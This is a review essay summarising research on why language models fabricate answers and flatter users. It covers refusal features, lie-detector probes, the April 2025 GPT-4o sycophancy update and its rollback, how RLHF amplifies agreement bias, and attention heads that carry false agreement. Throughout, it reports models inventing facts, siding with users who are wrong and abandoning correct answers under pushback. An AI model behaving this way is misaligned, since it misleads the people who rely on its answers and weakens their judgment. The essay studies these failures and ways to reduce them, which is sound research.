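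They then used sparse autoencoders to record which features were active on the last token of each name. A feature's score was the share of unknown names that activated it minus the share of known names that did, or the reverse for features that respond to known names. An "unknown" feature active for 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. They took each feature's lowest score across the four types of item and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. This favored features that worked for all four types, since one that worked only for films would score low on the others. The "unknown" feature chosen in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine".

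Steering showed that these features affect behavior. Ferrando and colleagues asked the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown items of each type. Adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline to answer nearly all of them, and could make it decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often, and led it to invent a birth date for a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown. The added directions were about twice as large as the activations they changed. For comparison, the researchers also steered with random features at the same strength. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

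The dictionaries behind these features came from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Pre-training had therefore already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training seems to have connected it to declining. The signal had a different effect in the base model, where adding the "unknown" direction made later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name attend less to that name.

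Ferrando and colleagues also changed the assistant's weights so that no part of it could write to the "unknown" direction. The assistant then declined far less often. So declining depends on a separable mechanism, and without it the assistant guesses. An engineer can strengthen or weaken this mechanism, which limits fabrication, but the experiment did not find a part whose deletion would stop a model from fabricating.

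Post-training thus reverses the default, at least in Haiku. A base model that describes Batkin as a pickleball player is doing what pre-training selects for. If the assistant gave the same answer, a check installed by post-training would have failed. It is harder to decide whether such a failure departs from what post-training selected for. Models usually have some information about the people whose names they recognize, so training may have made familiarity a simple proxy for knowledge. Under that rule, we should expect a false answer about Karpathy.

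### Assistants that answer by default

Other assistants do not decline by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested three small assistants on 784 factual questions. All three got between 30% and 32% right, but they differed widely in how often they declined questions about events after their training data ended. Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of those it failed to answer correctly, Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between.

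Qwen never declined a question about earlier events, although it got two thirds of the obscure ones wrong. Whether it declines seems to depend more on a recent date in the question than on missing knowledge. Kazei searched a dictionary of 32,768 features and found one that produces the opening of Qwen's usual refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff", but none that marks a false answer. The dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it may have missed such a feature. Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default and that its false answers come from its ordinary answering process with a fact missing.

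Steering Qwen toward declining changed how its replies opened more than whether it went on to answer. When the steering was nearly as large as the activations themselves, 97% of formerly wrong replies opened like a refusal, but only 30% ended as one. The rest went on to give an answer, and forcing the model to start with the opening words of a refusal had about the same effect. Steering the other way left nearly all correct answers intact and turned most refusals into wrong answers, so there was little sign that Qwen knew the answers it had declined to give.

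Kazei suggests that post-training determines whether a model answers or declines by default. Meta trained Llama 3 to decline questions that it had confidently answered wrongly, and Kazei found no similar stage in the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues note that Google did train Gemma 2 on some examples that encourage declining, which would fit its position between the other two models. Three models are too few to establish the cause, but the differences between them show that not all assistants decline by default.

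The evidence is also thinner outside English. A later experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B boosted features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin. At double strength, the model's probability that Batkin plays basketball rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top guess. In Arabic, a similar boost raised the probability of the word for "ball" from 18.7% to 28% at single strength but cut it to 5.2% at double strength. The boosted features may have represented basketball rather than general familiarity with a name. A removal test also failed, because deleting Jordan's features from the English prompt did about as much damage as deleting the same number of random features.

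*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding requests that no correct program could satisfy. Of the responses, 54% were code with no basis in anything real and 31% were refusals. On requests that the models could satisfy, they wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. If these models decline by default, a request for code easily overrides that default.

### What lie detectors measure

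Astral Codex Ten claims that a model shows internal activity related to deception when it fabricates, which is more than any of these results show. The claim suggests that the model represents the truth, or at least its own ignorance, and misleads the user anyway. The closest experiments are on lie detectors, which are probes that distinguish lies from honest statements.

Some of these probes work well on the lies that researchers give them. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason. However, writing a deceptive argument is different from guessing a birthday.

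The same problem affects detectors that use factual statements. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes one probe whose training data pair statements of fact with instructions to be honest or deceptive. For a second probe, the researchers told models to be honest or to lie about which country a famous city is in, then asked whether the last message had been a lie. The second probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no. The researchers also kept only responses for which the model knew the true answer. That is sensible for studying lies, but it excludes the cases in which the model doesn't know the answer.

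*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classes the method in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) among those that train a classifier on correct and incorrect responses. Such a classifier can learn to predict errors without detecting any intent to deceive. Similarly, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that several probes that their developers present as deception detectors in effect learn to detect lies.

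Ferrando and colleagues come closer to measuring fabrication itself by excluding questions that an assistant declined and looking for features that differed between its right and wrong answers. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, the best feature scored 73.2, where 100 is perfect separation and 50 is guessing. The texts that activated it most included one about a shooting "for reasons unknown" and one about a fire whose cause was still under investigation, so it seems to track missing information. The forum post *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that Llama 3.1 8B has separate representations of whether a question has an answer and whether the model will abstain.

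These results support a weaker claim than Astral Codex Ten's. A model can have an internal signal that it lacks the answer and still guess. To show deception, researchers would have to find that a detector trained on known lies also responds to fabricated answers, and rule out that it is responding only to uncertainty or falsehood.

### False answers that look like memories

Even the sign that a model lacks knowledge is unreliable. Cheang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might write "Chicago" because Obama's name and Chicago often appear together, although he was born in Honolulu. If the same model writes that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland, it is guessing with little information from her name.

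To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as associated with the name if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 8,787 false answers, 1,406 met this test. These errors mostly involved popular subjects, and the model produced them through much the same internal process as correct answers.

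A probe on the last token distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability that the model gave to its answer scored 0.86 and 0.49 respectively. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and reveal little about whether what it recalls is true. Their labeling guarantees part of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers, since they selected associated errors for their strong dependence on the name. But the resemblance also appeared when they disrupted other parts of the process.

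The false answer about Karpathy looks like an error of association, since he and the paper both belong to the history of deep learning. If so, a better detector of unfamiliar names would not have prevented it.

### Missing facts and overridden facts

A model can also give a false answer when it has stored the true one. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at that club.

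When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. The recall test was strict because a model had to answer four differently worded questions, two of them in reverse. Wikipedia is the kind of text developers are most likely to train on, so the result provides little evidence about whether models can recall private people's birthdays.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler test that needs no access to the original passage. They reword a question without adding hints and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they treat the fact as accessible. If every version produces a confident false answer, the fact is probably absent or out of reach. They compare errors on accessible facts to people answering "two" when asked how many animals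 of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah.

Kim and colleagues applied the test to 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, and found that the methods for reducing it worked far better on accessible facts. About ten rewordings of each question were enough for fairly stable labels. But on a typical question in the accessible group, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly and Llama 13%, so some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses.

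A controlled experiment shows how the two failures can differ internally. In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) taught Qwen2.5-3B invented five-digit codes for 1,600 identifiers, so they knew exactly which facts it had stored. When the prompt contained a different code from the one in training, the two codes interfered. After thorough training, the model got the first digit of its stored code right about 77% of the time, but its accuracy fell to near chance by the last digit without a matching drop in confidence.

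The model invented codes when asked about identifiers that were not in its training data. It had declined such questions before the extra training, so teaching it new facts had stopped it from declining, even though the training included no false answers. Liang and colleagues could still distinguish fabrication from correct recall by the model's activations, which lay close to a stored pattern during correct recall and far from all of them during fabrication. This distance separated the two without rejecting any correct answers. They report a similar separation for ordinary factual questions, where researchers have less control over what the model has learned.

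Competition can come from a model's stored knowledge as well as from the prompt. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about the technology entrepreneur Elon Ganor in which the words "Elon" and "tech" pulled a model toward Elon Musk. *PRISM* (2026) reports that stored knowledge sometimes overrode correct evidence in the prompt, while models that lacked the knowledge were vulnerable to misleading text.

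Calling a false answer an aberration makes more sense when the model has stored the correct fact than when it hasn't. If something overrides a stored fact, an engineer can look for what interfered. If the fact was never stored, the model can guess without any such interference, and the only thing that can have failed is the check that should have led it to decline.

### Training a model to recognize what it knows

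This picture suggests improving that check, so that a model declines when it lacks the particular fact, even if the name is familiar. Cheang and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3 8B to do this by training it on 1,000 false answers replaced with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. When the false answers were unassociated guesses, the model learned to decline 82% of new questions of that kind. But it declined only 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors, and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that produced them.

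Another approach is to match the training examples to what the model already knows. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), one variant of this method recognized more of the unanswerable questions in tests with false premises and invented concepts. It also declined to answer ordinary factual questions more often than the other variants, so part of the gain may come from declining more in general.

A model can learn to refuse requests that look harmful without learning to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Post-training made the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, an open model, refuse 81.5% of a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 3.6% at an earlier stage. Yet *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that both sizes of the model still attempted more than eight in ten questions about real people and things, and gave false answers to roughly six or seven in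 ten.

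## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the training causes of sycophancy

An assistant may also give a false answer because the user wants to hear it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

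### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described the training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company did not report how much each change contributed, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven cause.

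The tests before release gave little warning of sycophancy, which none of them measured. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small share of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the evaluations and A/B test were positive, and later said this was the wrong decision.

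The software developer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's second account of the update to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". This comparison treats the failure as an aberration, and much of what happened fits that view. One release behaved worse than those before it, and withdrawing it undid the change. The update also misfunctioned by Floridi and colleagues' measure, because OpenAI already had a comparable product with less of the side effect, sycophancy.

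The update's sycophancy can also be seen as default behavior. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, and users in the A/B test approved of the result. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the reward signals didn't enforce this strongly enough. So although the update was abnormal compared with earlier releases, it was a normal result of the signals used to train it. How much the rollback fixed depends on how sycophantic the earlier versions were.

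### Sycophancy before the incident

Sycophancy was present before the April 2025 update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. According to the 2025 preprint, the version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, five months before the update. For a later experiment, the researchers easily found four posts on which that version had disagreed with the forum.

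Perez and colleagues (2022) had earlier examined whether sycophancy begins in pre-training. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, they gave models messages in which an invented user revealed an opinion and then asked a multiple-choice question on that subject. Larger models more often chose the answer that matched the user's opinion. Anthropic's large models did so even before training on human preferences, which then changed the rate only slightly.

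The forum post *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports a different result for OpenAI's base models on one of the same tests. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Rewording the prompt so that the reply began "I believe the best answer is" raised this to 56.7%, but the same change lowered the rate for another base model, davinci-002, from 53.5% to 52.6%. Two OpenAI models with further training were clearly sycophantic. The comparison doesn't show why Anthropic's base models agreed so much more, because the companies' models differed in their training text and in much else. It does show that pre-training doesn't always produce sycophancy, even in large models.

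Human preferences are the other possible cause. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training, in which people chose the more helpful of two answers. They described each answer by features such as whether it was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and being truthful also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

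However, agreeing with someone who is right is not a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined Anthropic's data and two other collections, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between collections, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data contain "localized agreement pressure" and do not uniformly teach flattery. The bias that could cause sycophancy is therefore smaller than the raw comparisons suggest.

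### How training enlarges a small bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that training on human preferences can amplify sycophancy. The paper divides this training into two stages. In the first, a reward model learns to score answers in a way that explains people's choices. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the difference between two scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. The agreeing answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

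In the second stage, training makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the model close to where it started. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard training pushes toward reward. If every agreeing answer scores 0.20 more than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β). A model that started out agreeing 20% of the time will agree about 41% of the time when β is 5 and 65% when β is 10. The raters' preference stayed at 55% throughout.

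Real answers of each kind vary in their scores, and the exact formula allows for this:

change in agreement rate = *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*

Here *p* is the starting rate of agreement, *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of e^(β × reward) over agreeing and correcting answers, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Sycophancy grows whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the starting model almost never accepts the false belief. With the same raters and a β of 5, an agreement rate of 1% rises only to 2.7%. Sycophancy should therefore grow most on questions where the model was already unsure, which are also the questions where it is prone to fabricate.

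Training does not always increase agreement when most raters lean toward it. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but prefer the correction 95% of the time in the tenth. The nine comparisons add about 1.8 to the total score difference in favor of agreement, and the tenth subtracts about 2.9, so light training will reduce agreement. Under stronger training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can reverse this, because training weights answers exponentially by score.

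Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favor agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

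*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from this line of work that sycophancy is "not a fixable bug but a structural feature" of training on positive preferences. It argues that a choice between two answers cannot separate "better" from "more agreeable", and that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. But reward models favored the correction on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested, and on those prompts the same optimization reduced sycophancy. Training on preferences strengthens whatever tendency the ratings contain, so ratings that favored correction more often would make the model more willing to correct people.

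### Whether people prefer agreement

Cheng and colleagues tested how people respond to sycophantic answers in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them, chosen at random, talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The other half talked to a version instructed to treat those actions as unreasonable and unjustified.

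People who talked to the approving chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they also became more convinced that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on judgment were larger in the two other experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI did not weaken these effects, even though they trusted it less than a reply they believed a person had written.

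The experiment had no neutral chatbot, a weakness the researchers acknowledge. They found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to disapproval, which is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice. It also measured people's intentions right after the chat, not whether they later apologized.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic version and found that people did not prefer the extra sycophancy. The 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to the ordinary chatbot, some to one with an added instruction to help users feel confident in their leaning, and others to no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was already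 sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. People rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models near the level users prefer. The subject probably matters too, since people have more reason to want approval for how they treated a friend than for how they divided an investment.

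The two studies also show that the judgment of sycophancy depends on the standard used. The approving chatbot in the first study succeeded by users' ratings but failed if the standard is whether people repair their relationships. In the second study, the ordinary chatbot gave one-sided advice, yet people were more accurate on questions with a right answer when they used it than when they had no chatbot. It also narrowed, by about 0.22 standard deviations, the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions, while the more sycophantic chatbot hardly narrowed it at all. A sycophantic answer can still contain useful information, but more sycophancy reduces the benefit.

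### Changing signals, raters and release tests

If the cause lies in training, developers can change what training rewards. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Shapira and colleagues propose a more precise correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the example above, a penalty of 0.20 would exactly cancel the raters' bias.

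The model would then still agree with the false belief 20% of the time, because the penalty only prevents an increase. Applying the penalty also requires a way to detect agreement and to know that the user is wrong. Agreement can be subtle, as when an answer presents only the facts that suit the user, and a model trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit its flaws. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, though they cite earlier work that chose among several answers and reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal.

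Another option is to change who gives the ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because raters who hold a false belief tend to favor answers that share it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up button collects this kind of rating. Independent raters might help, but they may also like agreeable answers. Companies often check rating quality by measuring whether raters agree. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that such checks cannot remove a bias that the raters share. The paper is about bias from raters' working conditions, but the point applies equally to a shared preference for agreeable answers.

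OpenAI also promised to change its release process by adding tests for sycophancy and treating behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users opt in to an early testing phase and give direct feedback. These measures can stop a bad version from reaching the public, but they don't change what training produces. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, conclude that no fix during training is yet established, and cite experiments in which models trained on carefully filtered data were still sycophantic.

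### Sycophancy rates since 2025

There is little sign that sycophancy is steadily declining. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend in either direction. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models. Average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 for generation 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 2.0 score.

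The most recent figures come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who tested eight models in September 2026. A simulated user talked to each model for five rounds, repeating requests, pushing back or citing personal experience. A model failed if it gave in to pressure without new evidence, praised the user too much or otherwise let the user's wishes distort its answer. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of 390 scenarios and GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 64.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. Nearly all came after the first reply, so single-question tests would have missed most of them. The researchers built the test to favor scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed, so the rates in everyday use are probably lower.

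The same models did much better when the system prompt told them to put accuracy first. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%. How often these models resist pressure evidently depends heavily on their instructions, which helps to explain why OpenAI first responded in April 2025 by editing a system prompt. But the accuracy prompt made the models colder. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% in 110 other scenarios that tested whether a reply acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances. A third prompt, which asked for both warmth and accuracy, kept these failures at or below their original level in the four models tested and cut Gemini's sycophancy rate to 24.9%. The researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

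## False agreement and sincere agreement inside the model

A user tells an assistant that they believe 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what it thinks. If the assistant replies that it also thinks the answer is 5, its agreement is false. If the user had said 6, the same kind of reply would have been sincere. Both replies repeat the user's number, so their wording doesn't show whether the same process inside the model produced them.

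Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared a model's activations during false agreement, sincere agreement and exaggerated praise, such as calling the user brilliant. They kept only questions the model could answer without help, since a model that doesn't know the answer may reasonably take the user's word for it. When asked neutrally, the model had to give the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the most likely alternative, and produce it in at least 40 of 50 attempts.

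The questions came from nine sets of simple arithmetic and factual statements, such as which country a city is in. To make sure that the praise was excessive, the researchers had the user introduce themselves as a mathematics professor at Caltech, who has done nothing brilliant by subtracting 12 from 18. They then calculated a direction for each behavior:

*w* = (average of *h* over replies with the behavior) − (average of *h* over replies without it)

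Here *h* is the list of activations at the end of the reply. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and sincere agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. At that depth, the model distinguished agreement from disagreement but hardly separated the two kinds of agreement. Their directions began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 their cosine was about 0.07. They moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

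Steering one behavior left the others largely unchanged. Averaged over Qwen's layers, steering along the false-agreement direction changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points and neither of the other two behaviors by more than 1.0. Steering along the praise direction changed praise by 9.3 points and neither of the others by more than 0.4. The effects were less separate in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering praise changed it by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

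These results don't require a part of the model devoted to false agreement. Suppose that the model represents agreement with the user along one direction, *a*, and falsehood along another, *f*, at right angles to it. False agreement then lies along *a* + *f* and sincere agreement along *a* − *f*, and the cosine between them is

(‖*a*‖² − ‖*f*‖²) / (‖*a*‖² + ‖*f*‖²)

In early layers, before the model has computed what is true, *f* is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. The cosine falls to 0.07 once *f* is 93% as long as *a*. Steering would also look selective, because adding *a* + *f* pushes the model toward both agreement and a false answer. These pushes work against each other when the user is right and together when the user is wrong. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how false agreement relates to honesty and deception more generally.

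The experiment also provides little evidence about how to reduce sycophancy. Most of the data came from templates, and the questions were so easy that the unsteered Qwen almost never agreed falsely. The researchers could therefore show that their direction produces false agreement, but they had almost none to remove. However, Qwen agreed with a user's false claim in 49.8% of its replies to a set of questions based on common misconceptions. Subtracting the direction at eight times the strength used in the main experiment lowered this only to 45.3%. Correct agreement barely changed, falling from 6.2% to 6.0% of replies.

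### How an opinion reaches the answer

A direction shows that two states differ, but not how a user's opinion changes the answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced the opinion's effect through attention heads, which move information between tokens. They used multiple-choice science questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user endorsed a wrong option. For example, the model would choose helium, but switch to hydrogen when the user said "I believe the answer is (B)".

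The researchers used patching, which meant running the model with and without the user's opinion, copying some activations from the run without it into the run with it, and checking whether the right answer came back. If it did, those activations had helped to carry the opinion's effect. They also ran a version with no opinion in which helium and hydrogen had swapped letters. In that version the model's answer changed from D to B because the correct option had moved, so comparing the two cases separates how the model handles an opinion from how it ordinarily finds an answer.

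Llama computed its answer from layer 17 onward, whether or not the user had stated an opinion. But the opinion began to have an effect around layer 12, through a small number of attention heads. Patching four of these heads reduced false agreement from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers had selected questions on which the model falsely agreed. In the two other models they tested, the opinion's effect was spread over more heads. Patching ten heads left false agreement at 18.6% in Mistral 7B and 23.0% in Gemma 2 9B.

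Unlike ablation, patching needs a second run in which the user expresses no opinion, so it isn't a practical repair. In Llama, ablating (switching off) a single head restored the right answer on up to 44% of these questions, and no single ablation lowered accuracy by more than 6 percentage points when the user expressed no opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the best single ablation restored 16% and 18%, and the largest drop in accuracy was about 5 points.

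The early heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. When the user called hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element" instead of naming it or its letter, eight of the ten most influential heads stayed the same. When the researchers copied an early head's output into an unrelated question, the first question's wrong answer became only slightly more likely. The effect was about a fifth as large as that of copying outputs from the later heads that retrieve answers.

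Those later heads work normally during false agreement, but they retrieve the wrong option because the user pointed to it. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a few heads still copy whichever option they attend to, but a persuasive message shifts their attention to the wrong one.

### Giving in to "Are you sure?"

Users can also apply pressure without suggesting an answer. When the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads in Llama were the same as when the user suggested an answer. Several of the others held information about the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues think these heads suppress it.

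Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tried to reduce this kind of sycophancy in two smaller models. Each model answered a question, the user expressed doubt, and the model answered again. The researchers trained probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from cases where it kept one, then steered against the directions the probes found. In the table, "abandoned" is the share of correct first answers that became wrong, and the accuracy figures are for the first and second answers.

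| | Gemma 3 4B: abandoned | Gemma: accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B: abandoned | Llama: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No intervention** | 40.7% | 52.4%, then 42.6% | 51.7% | 51.8%, then 37.2% |
| **Instruction to stay truthful** | 40.7% | 62.8%, then 48.1% | 37.5% | 58.5%, then 48.2% |
| **Random direction in attention heads** | 45.1% | 50.0%, then 42.7% | 42.7% | 54.2%, then 39.0% |
| **Steering feed-forward layers** | 43.9% | 50.0%, then 39.6% | 44.4% | 53.8%, then 39.8% |
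| **Steering attention heads** | 34.4% | 54.8%, then 53.6% | 25.0% | 51.2%, then 49.3% |

Steering the attention heads worked best and hardly affected the first answers. In Llama, though, steering in a random direction produced about a third of the reduction, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing the heads at all. Steering the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, made Gemma slightly worse, even though the probes on those layers were up to 97.3% accurate.

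The steered models still corrected wrong answers when the user doubted them. Judging by the figures, the user's doubt led Gemma to correct a wrong first answer on about 12% of all questions before steering and 18% after it, while Llama's share was nearly unchanged, at 12% and 11%. The benefits of steering varied on other tests. It lowered the rate at which Gemma abandoned its answers from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, but only from 52.4% to 51.5% on a set of school science questions.

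Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a "truthful" direction from earlier research. This made both of its answers more accurate but did not make it less likely to give in. Even if false agreement is partly falsehood, as the simple sum *a* + *f* supposes, making a model more truthful is not enough to keep it from giving in.

### When perfect separation means little

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) argue that sycophancy has at least three modes. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to play a person who values harmony, one who seeks approval or one who fears conflict, and gave each character the same 948 situations. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who has unspoken concerns about her treatment. All three characters thanked the doctor and kept quiet about the concerns.

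A language model that read only the replies identified the character 57.8% of the time, while a linear probe on Gemma's activations separated the three modes perfectly from layer 14 onward. Jain and colleagues conclude that the modes differ inside the model even though they produce very similar text.

The comparison exaggerates the contrast. The judge chose among five characters, including a neutral one and a bluntly honest one, so guessing would have scored 20%. It averaged about 46% on the three sycophantic characters. It also worked from a written rubric, while the probe was fitted to labeled examples, and a text classifier trained on such examples might have done better. Most importantly, the probe read the activations at the end of the prompt, before Gemma generated any text. The prompts contained different descriptions of the character to play, so the probe could succeed by detecting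 which description the prompt contained.

Perfect separation is also easier to achieve when there are many activations. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper in any way, provided they aren't in a row, but not always four. In *d* dimensions, the limit is *d* + 1 points. Each layer of Gemma 2 9B represents a token with 3,584 numbers, and the training data contained 3,032 examples, so a linear probe that used all the numbers could fit almost any labels, including random ones.

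Random labels would not let a probe succeed on new examples, however, and this probe was perfect on situations it had not seen. The modes must therefore differ in some consistent way. But when there are thousands of activations, a tiny difference is enough. Suppose two groups differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each activation, and that the activations vary independently. Adding them up gives a separation of

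0.1 × √3,584 ≈ 6 standard deviations

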